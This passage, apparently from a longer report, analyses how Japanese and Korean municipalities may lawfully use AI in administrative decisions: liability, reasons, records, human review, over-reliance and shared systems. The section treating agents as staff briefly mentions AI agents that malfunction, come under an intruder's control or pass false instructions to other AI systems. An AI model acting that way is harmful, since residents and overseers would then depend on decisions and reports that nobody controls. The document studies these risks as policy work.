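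The other two combinations are harder, because one test suggests low risk and the other high risk. The ministry would decide such cases individually, according to how serious and likely the harm is and whether it can be undone. In the interim review's land tax example, if AI mistakes farmland for housing land, the owner can appeal and the office can correct the bill. But a later appeal may be useless to someone who urgently needs protection and is overlooked by AI.

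Much of a town hall's work falls between the extremes. Comparing a family's income with a limit is routine, but a refusal goes straight to the family. The two tests are more useful for clearing obviously harmless uses than for settling doubtful ones. That may still help, since fear of breaking an unknown rule seems to be one reason offices hold back from using AI.

The ministry considers machine-learning AI riskier than rule-based AI because it is more likely to behave unexpectedly. An office can test rule-based AI on enough cases to be fairly sure of its behaviour. When software is much better than people at a task, such as spotting damage in photographs of bridges, an official who rechecks every result may introduce more mistakes than they remove. The ministry has not decided what to require in such cases, especially where lives are at stake.

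One member of the study group suggested setting such a system to flag anything even slightly doubtful, so people could safely skip checking whatever it cleared (minutes of the February 2026 meeting). This might suit a depopulating town with many old bridges and no engineer. But a more cautious system raises more false alarms, and the town would have to pay someone to inspect every bridge it flagged.

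The ministry also postponed deciding how offices may use AI to choose whom to investigate. The proposals therefore largely leave out household and child abuse screening, even though a mistake there can do more harm than one in most permit decisions.

### The agent as a member of staff

The ministry's February 2026 draft left out AI agents because so few offices used them that there were not enough examples. By May, the ministry had a legal theory for them, based on how town halls already work.

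A mayor can't read every file, so internal rules let a section chief approve ordinary cases, and clerks do most of the assessment. Legally, they are assisting the mayor, who is the administrative agency. The disposition is therefore the mayor's, and the municipality pays compensation if it is unlawful. The ministry argues that an AI agent can fit into the same arrangement. An official would give the AI its goal, and the legal effect and responsibility would stay with the mayor. On this view, Japan needs no new statute making the AI an official's legal representative.

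The ministry reasons similarly about the judgement itself. Since the law already expects an agency to leave the substance of many decisions to its staff, the agency may also leave it to AI to a considerable extent.

For appeals, however, the ministry infers from the rules on disqualification that the law requires a human to actually make the judgement. The official who examines an appeal, known as the review officer, must not have taken part in the original decision. AI may help prepare the review officer's opinion but may not decide its conclusion. According to the minutes of an October 2025 meeting, members of the study group had argued that human review would matter more as AI took on more of the original decisions.

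The comparison with staff works well for liability. A resident can take a complaint to the town hall without finding out which company built the agent or which model it runs on. The comparison works less well for control. The mayor is responsible for clerks partly because he or she can give them orders, discipline them and ask them what happened. A clerk can also object to an instruction that seems illegal. The mayor's control over an agent depends partly on a supplier, which may change the underlying model, and a small office may not notice.

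The ministry accepts that AI differs from staff in important ways. It wants rules on which work offices may leave to AI and on the checks before and after that work. It mentions agents that malfunction, fall under an intruder's control or pass false instructions to other AI systems. The rules would be guidance, which is easier to update than a statute but gives residents less to rely on in court.

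It is also not entirely clear whether the proposals, which leave much of the judgement to AI, would let an office issue a disposition that no official has seen. In October, study group members had warned that merely declaring a decision human would not solve the problem of responsibility. They thought that whether to allow fully automated decisions was ultimately a question for parliament, which could provide for them by law if it also created suitable safeguards.

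In practice, the proposals treat refusals and approvals differently. An official must check the reasons for a refusal or a sanction, so somebody has to look at the case. For an approval, the ministry only considers it desirable to prepare reasons. An office could perhaps let AI grant straightforward applications and send the rest to a person. This would not harm most applicants, but a wrong approval can harm others, such as the neighbours of a building that should not have received a permit.

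### Giving reasons

Under Japan's Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that refuses an application or imposes a sanction must normally explain why. The recipient should be able to tell from the notice itself which facts the agency relied on, which law it applied and how its published criteria led to the result. In 2011 the Supreme Court cancelled the revocation of an architect's licence because the notice did not explain how the criteria applied.

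The duty to give reasons exists because officials who have to justify a decision are likely to think about it more carefully, and because the recipient learns what to challenge. The ministry would let AI write the reasons as long as an official checks that they are right.

Rule-based AI can meet this requirement fairly easily. If the program refuses everyone whose income is above a limit, the notice can give the income, the limit and the provision that sets it. Decisions by machine-learning AI are harder to explain. Some techniques show which inputs pushed a score up or down, but members of the study group pointed out that this identifies a cause, not a justification. A family may learn that its electricity use lowered its score without learning why electricity use should affect its right to a benefit.

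Generative AI can write a clear and legally plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how the system reached its result. An official who sees only the explanation may find nothing wrong with it. The official's review is useful only if it compares the stated reasons with the documents in the file, which takes up some of the time the AI saved.

One idea at the October meeting was to let AI explain the first decision and have a person review the case only on appeal. This would save more work and might be acceptable for small, easily corrected matters. It would work badly for people who are ill, poorly informed or used to accepting what the town hall tells them. In its May proposals, the ministry chose the stricter course.

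Agencies must also publish criteria for deciding applications. The ministry suggests that if an AI system applies a threshold missing from these criteria, the agency may have to add it. At the February meeting, a member raised a related difficulty about applicants who compete for limited permits or a fixed budget. Families compete in the same way in towns where nursery places are scarce. A refused family can't tell whether it was treated equally unless it knows its own points and how the office ranked it against others.

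### Keeping records

A court reviewing a discretionary decision looks mainly at how the agency reached it. The agency may have acted unlawfully if it ignored an important factor or considered an irrelevant one. An agency that uses AI therefore needs records of the factors the system used.

The ministry lists records that may be necessary, including records of how the developers built the system and prepared its data, the inputs and outputs when the office used it, and the facts and criteria that supported the decision. It would limit record-keeping to what is reasonable, so that the work does not use up the time the office saves.

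Someone facing the loss of a licence can ask before the hearing to see the documents behind the case. The ministry wants the same documents to be available whether or not the office used AI. Access to the software is less settled. For rule-based AI, study group members thought people needed the factors and thresholds but not the code, although someone defending a licence might be entitled to more. Suppliers may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The ministry has also not decided when logs count as official documents that anyone can request.

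These duties may be hard for a small municipality to meet alone. It can keep a copy of the application and the reasons for its decision, but its supplier probably holds the logs and the documentation of the model's training. If the contract doesn't give the municipality access to these records, it may be unable to defend even a sound decision.

### Which rules bind a Japanese town?

The guideline's intended readers are officials in national ministries and agencies. Municipalities would have to follow it where it restates a law that binds them, and the rest would be advice. The division depends on the source of the power the municipality is using:

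| What the municipality does | National law that applies |
|---|---|
| Makes a disposition under a national statute | Administrative Procedure Act and Administrative Complaint Review Act |
| Makes a disposition under its own ordinance | Administrative Complaint Review Act only |
| Gives informal guidance or consults the public | Neither act's rules on these activities; local rules may apply |

The national duty to give reasons therefore applies when a municipality refuses a child allowance, but not when it refuses a grant under its own ordinance. Municipalities generally have procedure ordinances that impose similar duties, and the resident can use the national appeal system in either case. Clerks need to know which parts of the guideline a court would enforce, although one study group member saw little point in telling municipalities which parts were binding, because the guideline is only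 guidance.

No final version of the guideline appears to have been published by early December 2026. Two other documents are easy to confuse with it. On 12 June, the government approved a revised guideline on how central government buys and uses generative AI, according to CADE's *Japan updates government guidelines for generative AI procurement and use* (2026). The ministries responsible for communications and industry also have a guideline for businesses, which covers municipalities too. An update due in March 2027 will deal with limiting AI agents' permissions and stopping them when something goes wrong, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). The ministry's separate study group on municipal AI still had open questions about agents when it met on 4 November, 日本時事新聞 reported.

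Municipalities can make stricter rules for themselves. Kobe adopted an ordinance in 2024 that requires the city to assess the risks before using AI in work that could seriously affect residents' rights, including dispositions. Because the requirement is in an ordinance, the assembly has a part in setting the conditions, and the mayor can't drop the requirement without asking the assembly to change the ordinance.

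A small depopulating town could quickly copy this big city's wording, but it would still need someone who understood the system well enough to assess it. Without that person, a clerk would be stamping a risk form filled in by the supplier, which would protect nobody.

### Korea's Article 20

South Korea's General Act on Public Administration took effect in 2021. Under Article 20, an administrative agency may make a disposition through a fully automated system, including one that uses AI, only if a statute provides for it and the disposition does not involve discretion.

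行政管理研究センター reports that Korea drew on section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017. Like Article 20, the German section requires specific legal authority and excludes discretion. It also excludes decisions with a margin of assessment, or room to judge whether a vague term such as "suitable" fits the facts. Article 20 mentions only discretion, so it is less clear whether a Korean agency could automate that kind of judgement.

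Germany also requires an agency to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the machine can't handle, if necessary by passing the case to an official. Article 20 contains no such safeguard, so each Korean statute that allows automation would have to add its own. A separate, looser German rule for social benefits lets an agency automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

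Some German lawyers consider section 35a largely symbolic, since parliament could always have allowed automation in a particular field without it. Much the same could be true of Korea's Article 20. Even so, because Article 20 requires a national statute, an agency can't start automating dispositions on its own initiative, and a county can't authorise automation through its own ordinance.

Korea has used this power at the border, where the food safety ministry has a system that can automatically accept import declarations for low-risk food at any hour. The rules are clear, the volume is large and the automated decision favours the importer. But the system handles a national agency's work and gives little help to a rural county office.

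Article 20 works best for benefits with fixed conditions, such as age or income. It is much less useful for emergency welfare, where an officer has to judge how serious a household's situation is. This kind of work takes up most of a rural welfare officer's time, so people still do most of it, even in short-staffed counties.

Article 20 also covers only full automation. If an official confirms each result, the agency needs no special statute, even if the official rarely disagrees with the software. The national system that lists households in crisis falls outside the article for this reason. An agency can therefore avoid asking parliament for permission by keeping a person at the end of the process, though in practice that person may not really decide.

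Finland, which changed its law in 2023, restricts the technology as well as the type of decision. Its agencies can automate a decision only with processing rules that people have written in advance, and Finnish lawyers understand this to exclude machine learning. Korea's article expressly allows AI and does not distinguish machine learning from systems that follow written rules. A Korean agency using machine learning would still have to give proper reasons for its decisions, which may limit it almost as much as Finland's law would.

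### Korea's AI framework act

Korea's AI framework act, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" AI, a category that includes systems for public decisions such as who qualifies for a service or what someone has to pay. Software that screens benefit claims could easily fall into that category.

Those duties fall on operators, which are organisations that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. An operator of high-impact AI must manage risks, explain the main grounds for the AI's results as far as technically possible, arrange human oversight and keep documents. It must also tell users beforehand that they are dealing with AI. A public body can be an operator, for instance if it runs an AI service for residents. A county that only buys software for its own staff may count as a user, in which case most of the duties fall on the supplier.

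When public bodies choose a high-impact product, they must also give priority to products whose effects on fundamental rights have been assessed. This could help a small county, which can ask for an existing assessment instead of having to write one, but it doesn't guarantee that the product suits the county's residents.

An AI system that meets every safety requirement in the framework act still needs the statutory authority required by Article 20 to decide a claim. Korea's privacy law lets people refuse some fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation, but it excludes dispositions made under Article 20. For those, residents have to rely on the ordinary rules about reasons and appeals.

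At a Korean administrative law society's meeting on 1 September 2026, speakers argued that public bodies should be able to explain AI decisions and that people should be able to object to them (전자신문, *공공·행정 AI 활용, 설명성 갖추고 이의제기 가능해야*, 2026). The government was already planning public AI agents, including some that would bring welfare to people who had not applied for it.

### A refused claim in both countries

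Suppose Japan and Korea each have a statute granting a heating allowance to every household below an income limit. A widow in a shrinking mountain town applies. She gave up one of her two part-time jobs in the spring, but the records still show both wages. The software counts both, calculates that her income is over the limit and recommends refusal.

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The mayor in law; under the ministry's proposals AI may do much of the assessment | The county head in law; a system may decide alone if the allowance statute permits it |
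| Who gives reasons? | The mayor's office, after an official checks them | The county head's office |
| Who hears an appeal? | Usually the mayor, with a review officer and normally an outside board | A provincial appeals commission; the county head can also reconsider |
| Who pays for an error? | The town, if the legal conditions are met | The county, if the legal conditions are met |

The Korean system could lawfully refuse her claim without any official seeing it, because an income limit leaves no discretion. In Japan, an official should at least check the reasons. That check might not help her, because the official would probably look at the same outdated record. In either country, she can easily find the mistake if the notice lists both wages, but she has little chance of finding it if the notice includes only the refusal.

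The size of the municipality matters most on appeal. A Japanese town has to find a review officer who had no part in the refusal. An office as small as Pippu's may have only a few people who know the subject, and they all work together. The outside board adds some independence, but the mayor still rules on appeals against the mayor's own decisions. A Korean applicant can take a formal appeal to a body outside the county. Appeals about some Japanese benefits also go outside the municipality, such as those about public assistance, which go to the prefectural governor.

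If the widow wins, she gets the allowance she should have received. Compensation for further harm, such as high interest on money she borrowed to heat her house, is a separate matter. Both countries make the public body liable for an official's unlawful act, but she would generally have to show that the official acted intentionally or negligently.

Negligence is harder to prove when software made the mistake. If officials need not recheck routine output under the guideline, an official who relied on that output may have done nothing wrong. The widow would have to show that the town failed to test the system, keep its data current or react to earlier complaints. This is a good reason to require records of testing as well as of individual cases. The town might recover its costs from a supplier whose program was faulty, but here the program worked correctly on old data.

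The expected standard of care may also rise. A member of the Japanese study group argued that once public offices commonly use a type of AI, people will expect the quality of work it makes possible. A town that can't afford the software might then look careless for doing the job as it always has. Courts could allow for a small office's limited means, but that would do little for a resident harmed by a mistake.

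### When there is nothing to appeal

An applicant can't challenge a decision until one has been made, and an automated system might not make one. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, discusses an imaginary restaurant owner who applies online for a pandemic bonus. She reads on the final page that she is ineligible. No reasons are given, and she can't correct or resubmit the form. When she asks the office, she learns that the page was the formal refusal.

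Conticelli compared how lawyers in several countries would treat this case. Many accepted that the page could be a decision. She concludes that a refusal without reasons or a chance to be heard would probably be open to challenge, provided the applicant has standing. The owner can't tell whether she failed to qualify or made a typing mistake, which a clerk could have told her in a minute.

An even simpler design could prevent refusals. A member of the Japanese study group observed that an online form can disable the "submit" button until every box contains an acceptable answer. This saves the office from handling incomplete applications, but someone whose situation fits none of the boxes can't apply and so has no refusal to appeal. Japanese law normally requires an agency to ask for corrections to a defective application or refuse it, but with the button disabled, the agency does neither.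 A paper form and a person at the counter may protect the legal rights of older residents in a depopulating town better than access to the algorithm would.

Automatic payments raise a similar problem. If the state pays a benefit without waiting for applications, people the software misses receive no letter. Japan's rules on criteria and reasons for applications do not cover benefits that begin without an application. 行政管理研究センター notes that someone who sues to obtain such a benefit also faces stricter conditions than someone whose application was refused. The interim review leaves the question of new safeguards for these payments for later. Until then, offices could keep an application form alongside the automatic payment, so that anyone the software misses can apply and challenge a refusal.

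## Do officials still decide when AI prepares the answer?

Under the Japanese ministry's proposals, software could prepare the decision refusing the widow as long as an official checked the reasons. That check protects her only if the official might decide differently. When officials approve whatever the software recommends, the mayor keeps formal authority, but the software and the people who set it up control the decisions in practice.

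An office can reach this point without anyone choosing it. Officials may trust the software too much, lose the knowledge they would need to question it, or have no time to check its work. 황정윤, a researcher at a Korean institute for local administration, warns in *AI 시대, 지방행정의 역할에 대한 고찰* that the system could end up making the judgement while the official only approves it. This shift may be stronger in local than in central government, because local policy depends more on local circumstances, which standardised software captures poorly. Local governments also have limited time, information and money, which makes it hard for them to correct a system's results. 황정윤 argues this but did not test it.

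### Three minutes a case

Suppose an office receives 400 benefit applications a month. AI reads each one, applies the rules and recommends an answer, and one official has 20 hours a month to review the results. That leaves three minutes per case, which is enough time to read the recommendation and check the arithmetic, but not to open the attachments or ring an applicant whose payslips look out of date. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the official needs 100 hours a month.

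A court in Los Angeles works at nearly this pace. It receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which a creditor can win when the debtor does not respond. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues estimate in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) that court attorneys spend four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages. They audited 188 cases that the creditor had won. The court should have refused 4% outright and reduced the sum in 10%, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct before judgment. The law students who helped with the audit took about 14 minutes a case. These mistakes all got past manual review, so a few minutes of human attention is a weak safeguard even without AI.

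AI can also help the reviewer. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the file. In a controlled trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. With the same speedup, a 14-minute check would still take more than ten minutes, and 400 cases would take about 70 hours. The students also had more time than court staff do, so the trial can't show how well the assistant works at four minutes a case.

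Few depopulating towns would receive 400 applications a month for one benefit. With 40 applications, a clerk with the same 20 hours could spend half an hour on each. But the clerk may also run several other programmes and have little experience with this one, so a lack of knowledge could become a problem before a lack of time does.

### How far people defer to software

In some of the best-known experiments in public administration, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more persuaded by an algorithm than by a human expert. They asked participants in the Netherlands to make decisions about teachers and showed them a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The algorithm had no advantage in either the first study, with 605 people,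 or the second, with 904. In the second study, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to the algorithm, and the ethnic pattern did not reappear. The study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal made officials more alert to bias.

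People who trust an algorithm no more than an expert may still trust both too much. The second study also points to a problem for small towns, where officials know families by reputation. An official might accept a high risk score for a family the village dislikes but question the same score for a respected one, in which case human review would add the official's prejudices to the software's mistakes.

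Interviews also suggest that officials rarely just defer to algorithmic tools. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow asked front-line officials how they used these tools. Most often they combined the advice with their own judgement, and next most often they ignored it. Officials may not like to tell an interviewer that they just click "approve", though, so deference could be more common than the interviews suggest.

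In an experiment reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. The paper treats this difference as a sign of over-reliance. That seems too strong, because over-reliance should have lowered their accuracy when the model was wrong. But seeing the model's answers gave them little help in the cases that human review is supposed to catch.

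People can also rely on AI too little. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers who classified images accepted about 14% fewer of the AI's recommendations when others could see how much they relied on it. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviewed economic experiments since 2020 and concluded that the evidence does not support simple accounts of people avoiding algorithms.

Some Japanese offices deliberately make reliance on AI visible. Under one municipal guideline collected by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), several officials are to check generative AI output, and whoever drafts a document is to tell the person approving it that AI was used. Such a rule could lead officials to read more carefully or to keep quiet about using AI. At the end of 2024, however, 1,004 local governments had no guideline on generative AI, and ten months later more than half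 still had none.

A Japanese medical study suggests that people's trust in AI is difficult to adjust. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu gave physicians 20 cases from an AI system that takes patients' histories. An exercise meant to match the physicians' trust to the system's reliability did not significantly improve their diagnoses. Telling clerks in a training session to trust AI "appropriately" may not achieve much either.

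None of these experiments took place in a depopulating locality, and most participants were not municipal officials.

### Losing the ability to check

Officials usually learn to judge cases by handling them. After ten years of administering a benefit, a clerk may know that orchard workers earn most of their income in autumn, so a low payslip in June is weak evidence of a low annual income. A successor who has only approved cases prepared by AI may never learn this.

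The evidence for such a loss is mostly testimony. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, concluded that AI in American state and local administration can erode institutional knowledge and add to workers' load. A British official interviewed for *Fault Lines* (2026) described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary described something completely different, and the client might have received the wrong care plan if the social worker had not read it. Someone who did not know the case might not have noticed the error.

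The risk is greatest where an office uses AI because it lacks expertise. Kosai, a slowly shrinking city of under 60,000 in Shizuoka Prefecture, has a tool that drafts about 80% of the specification for a new computer system, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省). The tool helps a generalist clerk produce the document, but is less likely to help the clerk notice if the specification leaves the city no way to recover its data when the contract ends.

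AI might preserve some knowledge too. At the July 2026 meeting of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications study group on municipal AI, one participant suggested using it to store what experienced officials know but have never written down. This could help a village like Ueno, which has no sure way of passing on such knowledge. But staff would still need to recognise when a plausible answer is wrong, which is harder than looking one up. They could stay in practice by preparing a few cases a month without AI and comparing their answers with the AI's. This would also show how often the two differ.

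### Must someone check every case?

Japanese officials and their advisers have not settled this question. The study group on administrative law worried that software could unintentionally replace officials' judgement. But in its 2025 interim review, the group suggested that as staff become scarcer, offices might stop double-checking AI's examination of an application, provided an official still made the final decision. That official would then rely on an examination nobody had double-checked, which comes close to the substitution the group feared.

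In its May 2026 proposals, the ministry went further and suggested that staff need not recheck AI output in routine work. It counted as routine the simpler parts of examining a permit application, such as comparing an applicant's finances with the required standard and collecting similar past cases. If the AI misses the one past case that favours the applicant, the official who decides the permit is unlikely to notice.

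The ministry also argues that when AI is far more accurate than people, having people recheck its work may add errors. This can happen even with a fairly careful reviewer. Suppose the AI gets 1% of the 400 cases wrong, or four. The reviewer catches half of these but also wrongly overturns 1% of the 396 correct results, or about four, which leaves about six errors. If the AI gets 5% wrong, the same reviewer cuts 20 errors to about 14. With this reviewer, checking reduces errors only when the AI is wrong in more than about 2% of cases.

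The calculation also depends on whether the reviewer can get information the software didn't have. Someone rechecking a photograph of a bridge can't, but an official who phones a benefit claimant can, as Korean welfare officers do when they visit people on the national list. The ministry's argument therefore applies much better to bridge inspection than to welfare.

The separate study group on municipal AI heard in July 2026 that AI saves too little work if people check every case. Its minutes also record the view that people alone may find it hard to supervise more advanced AI, so having AI systems audit one another as well would be worth considering.

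A second AI system could help by picking out the cases where it disagrees with the first, so that an official can read them. It would be much less useful as a replacement for the official, because two systems that rely on the same outdated wage record would both refuse the widow, just as Kyoto's invoice agents could all misread the same bad scan.

### Discretion moves to the designers

Officials can lose discretion even if they check every case carefully, because someone has already decided which facts the software considers. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how discretion shifted in Dutch student grants and traffic fines in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). Officials first assessed cases themselves. Later they entered facts on a screen and the computer guided the decision, and eventually computers handled most cases from start to finish. Discretion moved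 to the people who turned the law into a program, because they had to settle questions the law left open.

In the widow's case, the program's designer chose to take her wages from official records instead of asking for her latest payslip. A clerk making that choice at the counter would have affected one applicant, but the designer's choice affects every applicant who has recently lost work. With machine-learning AI, the important choices include which past cases to train it on and what score should trigger a visit. Officials may not recognise these as policy decisions, and the people who make them often work for a supplier.

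Moving discretion to the designers has advantages, because a written rule treats a clerk's friends and enemies alike, and the assembly can read it and demand a change, which it can't do with a clerk's habits. Front-line officials also keep some influence, for example through what they write in a visit report and how much they help with a form. But they can no longer make an exception unless the designers provide for one. 황정윤 therefore wants local governments to assess, before adopting a system, which judgements it would take over, and to have a guaranteed power to set exceptions and adjust the criteria to local conditions.

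### What human review promises residents

Residents seem to care whether a person is involved. In an online experiment in Japan, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Naomi Aoki asked about nursing care plans for older people. Participants trusted AI more when they learned that humans would remain part of the decision.

In an earlier online experiment in Japan, Aoki found that people expected to trust a government chatbot's answers moderately less on parental support than on sorting rubbish. Expected trust was slightly higher when the government said its aim was to give prompt or consistent answers. Residents may therefore accept AI more readily for simple questions than for personal ones, though the participants were reacting to an announcement and had not used the service.

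Neither experiment tested whether human review improves decisions. An office could therefore win trust by promising human review and then spend only three minutes on each case. It would be more honest to publish how long officials spend on a case and how often they change the AI's recommendation. A low rate of changes is hard to interpret, because the software may be accurate or the officials inattentive. An office could find out which by mixing a few test cases with known errors in among the real ones and counting how many errors officials catch.

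### Using the twenty hours well

Suppose the AI recommends 350 approvals and 50 refusals. Instead of spending three minutes on each case, the official could check all the refusals properly, which takes 12.5 hours, and spend the other 7.5 hours on 30 approvals chosen at random. The official would leave 320 approvals unread. This is reasonable if a wrong approval costs the town a little money and a wrong refusal leaves someone without heating, but not if a wrong approval endangers a third party.

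The random sample would also show how reliable the software is, though only slowly. If all 30 approvals are correct, the true error rate could still be nearly 10% (at 95% confidence). After a year without a mistake in 360 cases, the office could be fairly sure that the rate was below 1%, provided nobody had changed the software in the meantime.

A town with 40 applications a month would sample only three approvals. Even if it found no errors in a year, it could not rule out an error rate of 8%. It would have to pool its results with other towns that use the same system, or check all 40 cases, which takes ten hours and uses up much of the labour saved.

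Officials could write the reasons for refusals themselves, which takes longer than approving a draft but makes them open the file. AI-written explanations can make them less likely to do so. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. The human and AI together were no more accurate with the explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. If AI writes the draft, each fact should come with the passage that supports it, as in the Los Angeles assistant, so that the official can check it quickly.

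Better still, the official could answer a few factual questions before seeing the recommendation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who worked on parts of a problem without seeing the model's answer did not show the same gap between cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. In the widow's case, a good question would be "What work does the applicant have now?", because answering it properly requires a telephone call.

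A second official could also review each refusal, which would take another 12.5 hours a month. This would catch more mistakes if the second official did not know the first one's conclusion. In a small town hall the two probably share an office, so neighbouring towns could review each other's refusals if privacy rules allowed it. A second review would not help people whom screening software never flagged, because they have no refusal to review.

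Appeals are a poor substitute for checking, because they require the person who received the wrong answer to object. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. Benefit applicants may be more willing to object, but if ten of the 50 refusals each month were wrong and 6% of those ten applicants appealed, the office would hear from one of them about every two months.

Each appeal could still help many other people, since software repeats its mistakes. In Michigan, an automated system wrongly accused thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud, and 황정윤 cites the case as a warning to Korean local governments. If the widow won her appeal, the town should search its other refusals for people whose wages had changed since the records were last updated.

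## Who controls an AI system that many small towns share?

If the widow's town shares its software with neighbouring towns, people in those towns may have received the same wrong refusal, and it may be that none of the towns can correct the program. A small office can rarely build or audit an AI system, so it uses one that a company, a prefecture or the state runs. That operator may choose the model, write its instructions, hold the data, read the logs and be able to switch the system off.

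### Buying a ready-made service

The simplest way for towns to share an AI system is to subscribe to the same service. ExaWizards (2026), a Tokyo company, reported in February that 25 of Japan's 47 prefectures used its generative AI service for governments, and that over 200 public bodies had adopted it. Its figures do not show how many of these bodies are small towns.

The supplier decides which models to offer and when to replace them. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), an ordinary cloud service moves to the latest models as they appear. A version on a closed network gets them later, once the supplier has prepared them. If an office runs the software on its own servers, the model stays the same until the office arranges an update, but the office has to buy and maintain the servers. A depopulating town will rarely have anyone to maintain them, so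 it will probably choose a cloud service. It will get better models without any effort, but its software may answer the same question differently from one week to the next.

Municipalities and their suppliers have to settle most other matters by contract. At an April 2025 meeting of the ministry's working group on AI, one participant said municipalities needed to consider how to divide responsibility with their suppliers. Japan's security guideline also bars municipalities from putting confidential information into any cloud service they can join just by accepting standard terms. A village therefore needs a better arrangement before it can use AI for much of its work, but it has little bargaining power.

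### Buying together

According to 総務省's *自治体におけるAIの利用に関するワーキンググループ 報告書* (2025), several members of the working group thought it inefficient for many municipalities to run separate tenders, and small municipalities reported trouble justifying the cost. A joint purchase spreads the work of the tender and lets the participating municipalities share manuals and fixes.

Chiba Prefecture and eight of its cities jointly bought a welfare consultation system. The system masks personal details in the transcript, and an official then confirms that the text may go to the generative AI. No town or village took part, so the case does not show how well joint purchasing works for the smallest offices.

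In Aichi, the prefecture and 39 municipalities share a rule-based chatbot that answers questions about moving house, pregnancy and childbirth. The prefecture writes a basic set of answers and each municipality adapts them. This suits a small town, which only has to correct the few answers that are wrong locally. Dividing control this way works because a clerk can read and edit the answers, and it would be harder with a machine-learning model.

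Joint purchasing can also tie a whole region to one company. In June 2025 a working group member objected to making a model case of a service that bundled generative AI with a firm's other cloud products. According to the minutes, the member said people might see this as government-led lock-in.

### Tokyo's platform

Tokyo's metropolitan government has built a platform called A1 with GovTech Tokyo, a body it set up in 2023 and funds entirely. Officials with no programming skills can use A1 to make applications for their own work and share them with other municipalities. The project began after municipalities complained that they lacked know-how and that running AI cost too much, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo Govt. Builds Infrastructure to Expand Use of Generative AI* (2026). Sumida Ward used the platform to find local rules that still require paper documents or visual inspections. Ward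 officials said this was quicker and cheaper than hiring a contractor.

By July 2026, 53 Tokyo municipalities were using A1, each in a separate environment. Tokyo has only 49 wards and cities, so at least four of the 53 must be towns or villages. Most of Tokyo's towns and villages are on islands or in the western mountains, so the platform probably reaches some depopulating places.

Municipal staff write the instructions for the applications they build, which gives them more control than most subscriptions would. But Tokyo and GovTech Tokyo are also developing a shared tool for public assistance. It will search statutes, notices and past cases, and remind caseworkers of points they may have missed. Whoever decides which past cases the tool lists first will influence caseworkers in many offices.

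GovTech Tokyo employs more than a hundred digital specialists. A poor rural prefecture could not easily hire that many, though its municipalities need the help more than Sumida does.

### Gennai

Japan's national government has its own system, Gennai, which the Digital Agency opened to about 180,000 ministry employees in May 2026. In March its users could choose between one Amazon model and two from Anthropic. The agency has since contracted five Japanese companies to supply models for trials. It compares the models itself and wants to be able to switch if a supplier fails or withdraws, according to its September 2026 presentation *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について*. No small town could test models and arrange alternative suppliers on its own.

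Municipalities can run part of Gennai themselves. In April 2026 the Digital Agency released some of its code as open-source software, which anyone may copy, change and use to sell services. *Release of Government AI "GENAI" as Open Source Software (OSS)* (Digital Agency, 2026) lists reducing dependence on particular vendors as one aim. The release leaves out the models and the government's document collection, and the agency does not guarantee permanent maintenance. A second version, with tools for building agents, is due around February 2027. In October the agency also published standards for Gennai's governance, security and safety (Digital Agency, *Government AI GENAI*).

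A town that ran open-source code itself would choose the model and keep the logs. Most depopulating towns would have to pay a company to run it, so they would still rely on a supplier. They would be better off than with a closed product, though, because another company could take over running the same code.

The agency also planned a trial, from about October 2026 to September 2027, of a tool that lets municipal officials search laws, ministry notices and other official documents in ordinary language. The Digital Agency's policy for the trial (2026) requires each participating municipality to upload documents that all ministries and other participants can use, and to keep adding to them. These could include its ordinances, assembly minutes and plans. The municipality should also have a way of checking the answers and at least one official, who may have other duties, to manage the tool. This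 is a lot to ask of the smaller municipalities where 石川 found one person or nobody in charge of information technology.

The agency pays for the tool and, up to a limit, for use of the model. The municipality pays to prepare its data and connect its network. The agency keeps the logs, encrypted, on servers in Japan, and does not use what officials type to train Gennai's models. It plans to use the logs only for running and improving the service, analysing use and auditing, not for supervising municipalities. Even so, an official might hesitate to ask a state-run system how far a town may depart from a ministry's notice.

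### Twenty standard systems

Shared AI is much easier to build when every town stores its records the same way. Japanese law now requires municipalities to use systems that meet national specifications for 20 kinds of work, including resident registration, local taxes and public assistance. The original deadline was the end of March 2026, but some systems have later ones.

The ministry illustrates the problem with an imaginary resident born on 7 July 1985. One company's system stores her birthday as 3600707, where the 3 stands for the Shōwa era and the 60 for its sixtieth year. Another stores it as 19850707 and records her sex as a number instead of a word. Under the standard, every system stores the date as 1985-07-07. A tool built for the standard format can read records from any town that has adopted it.

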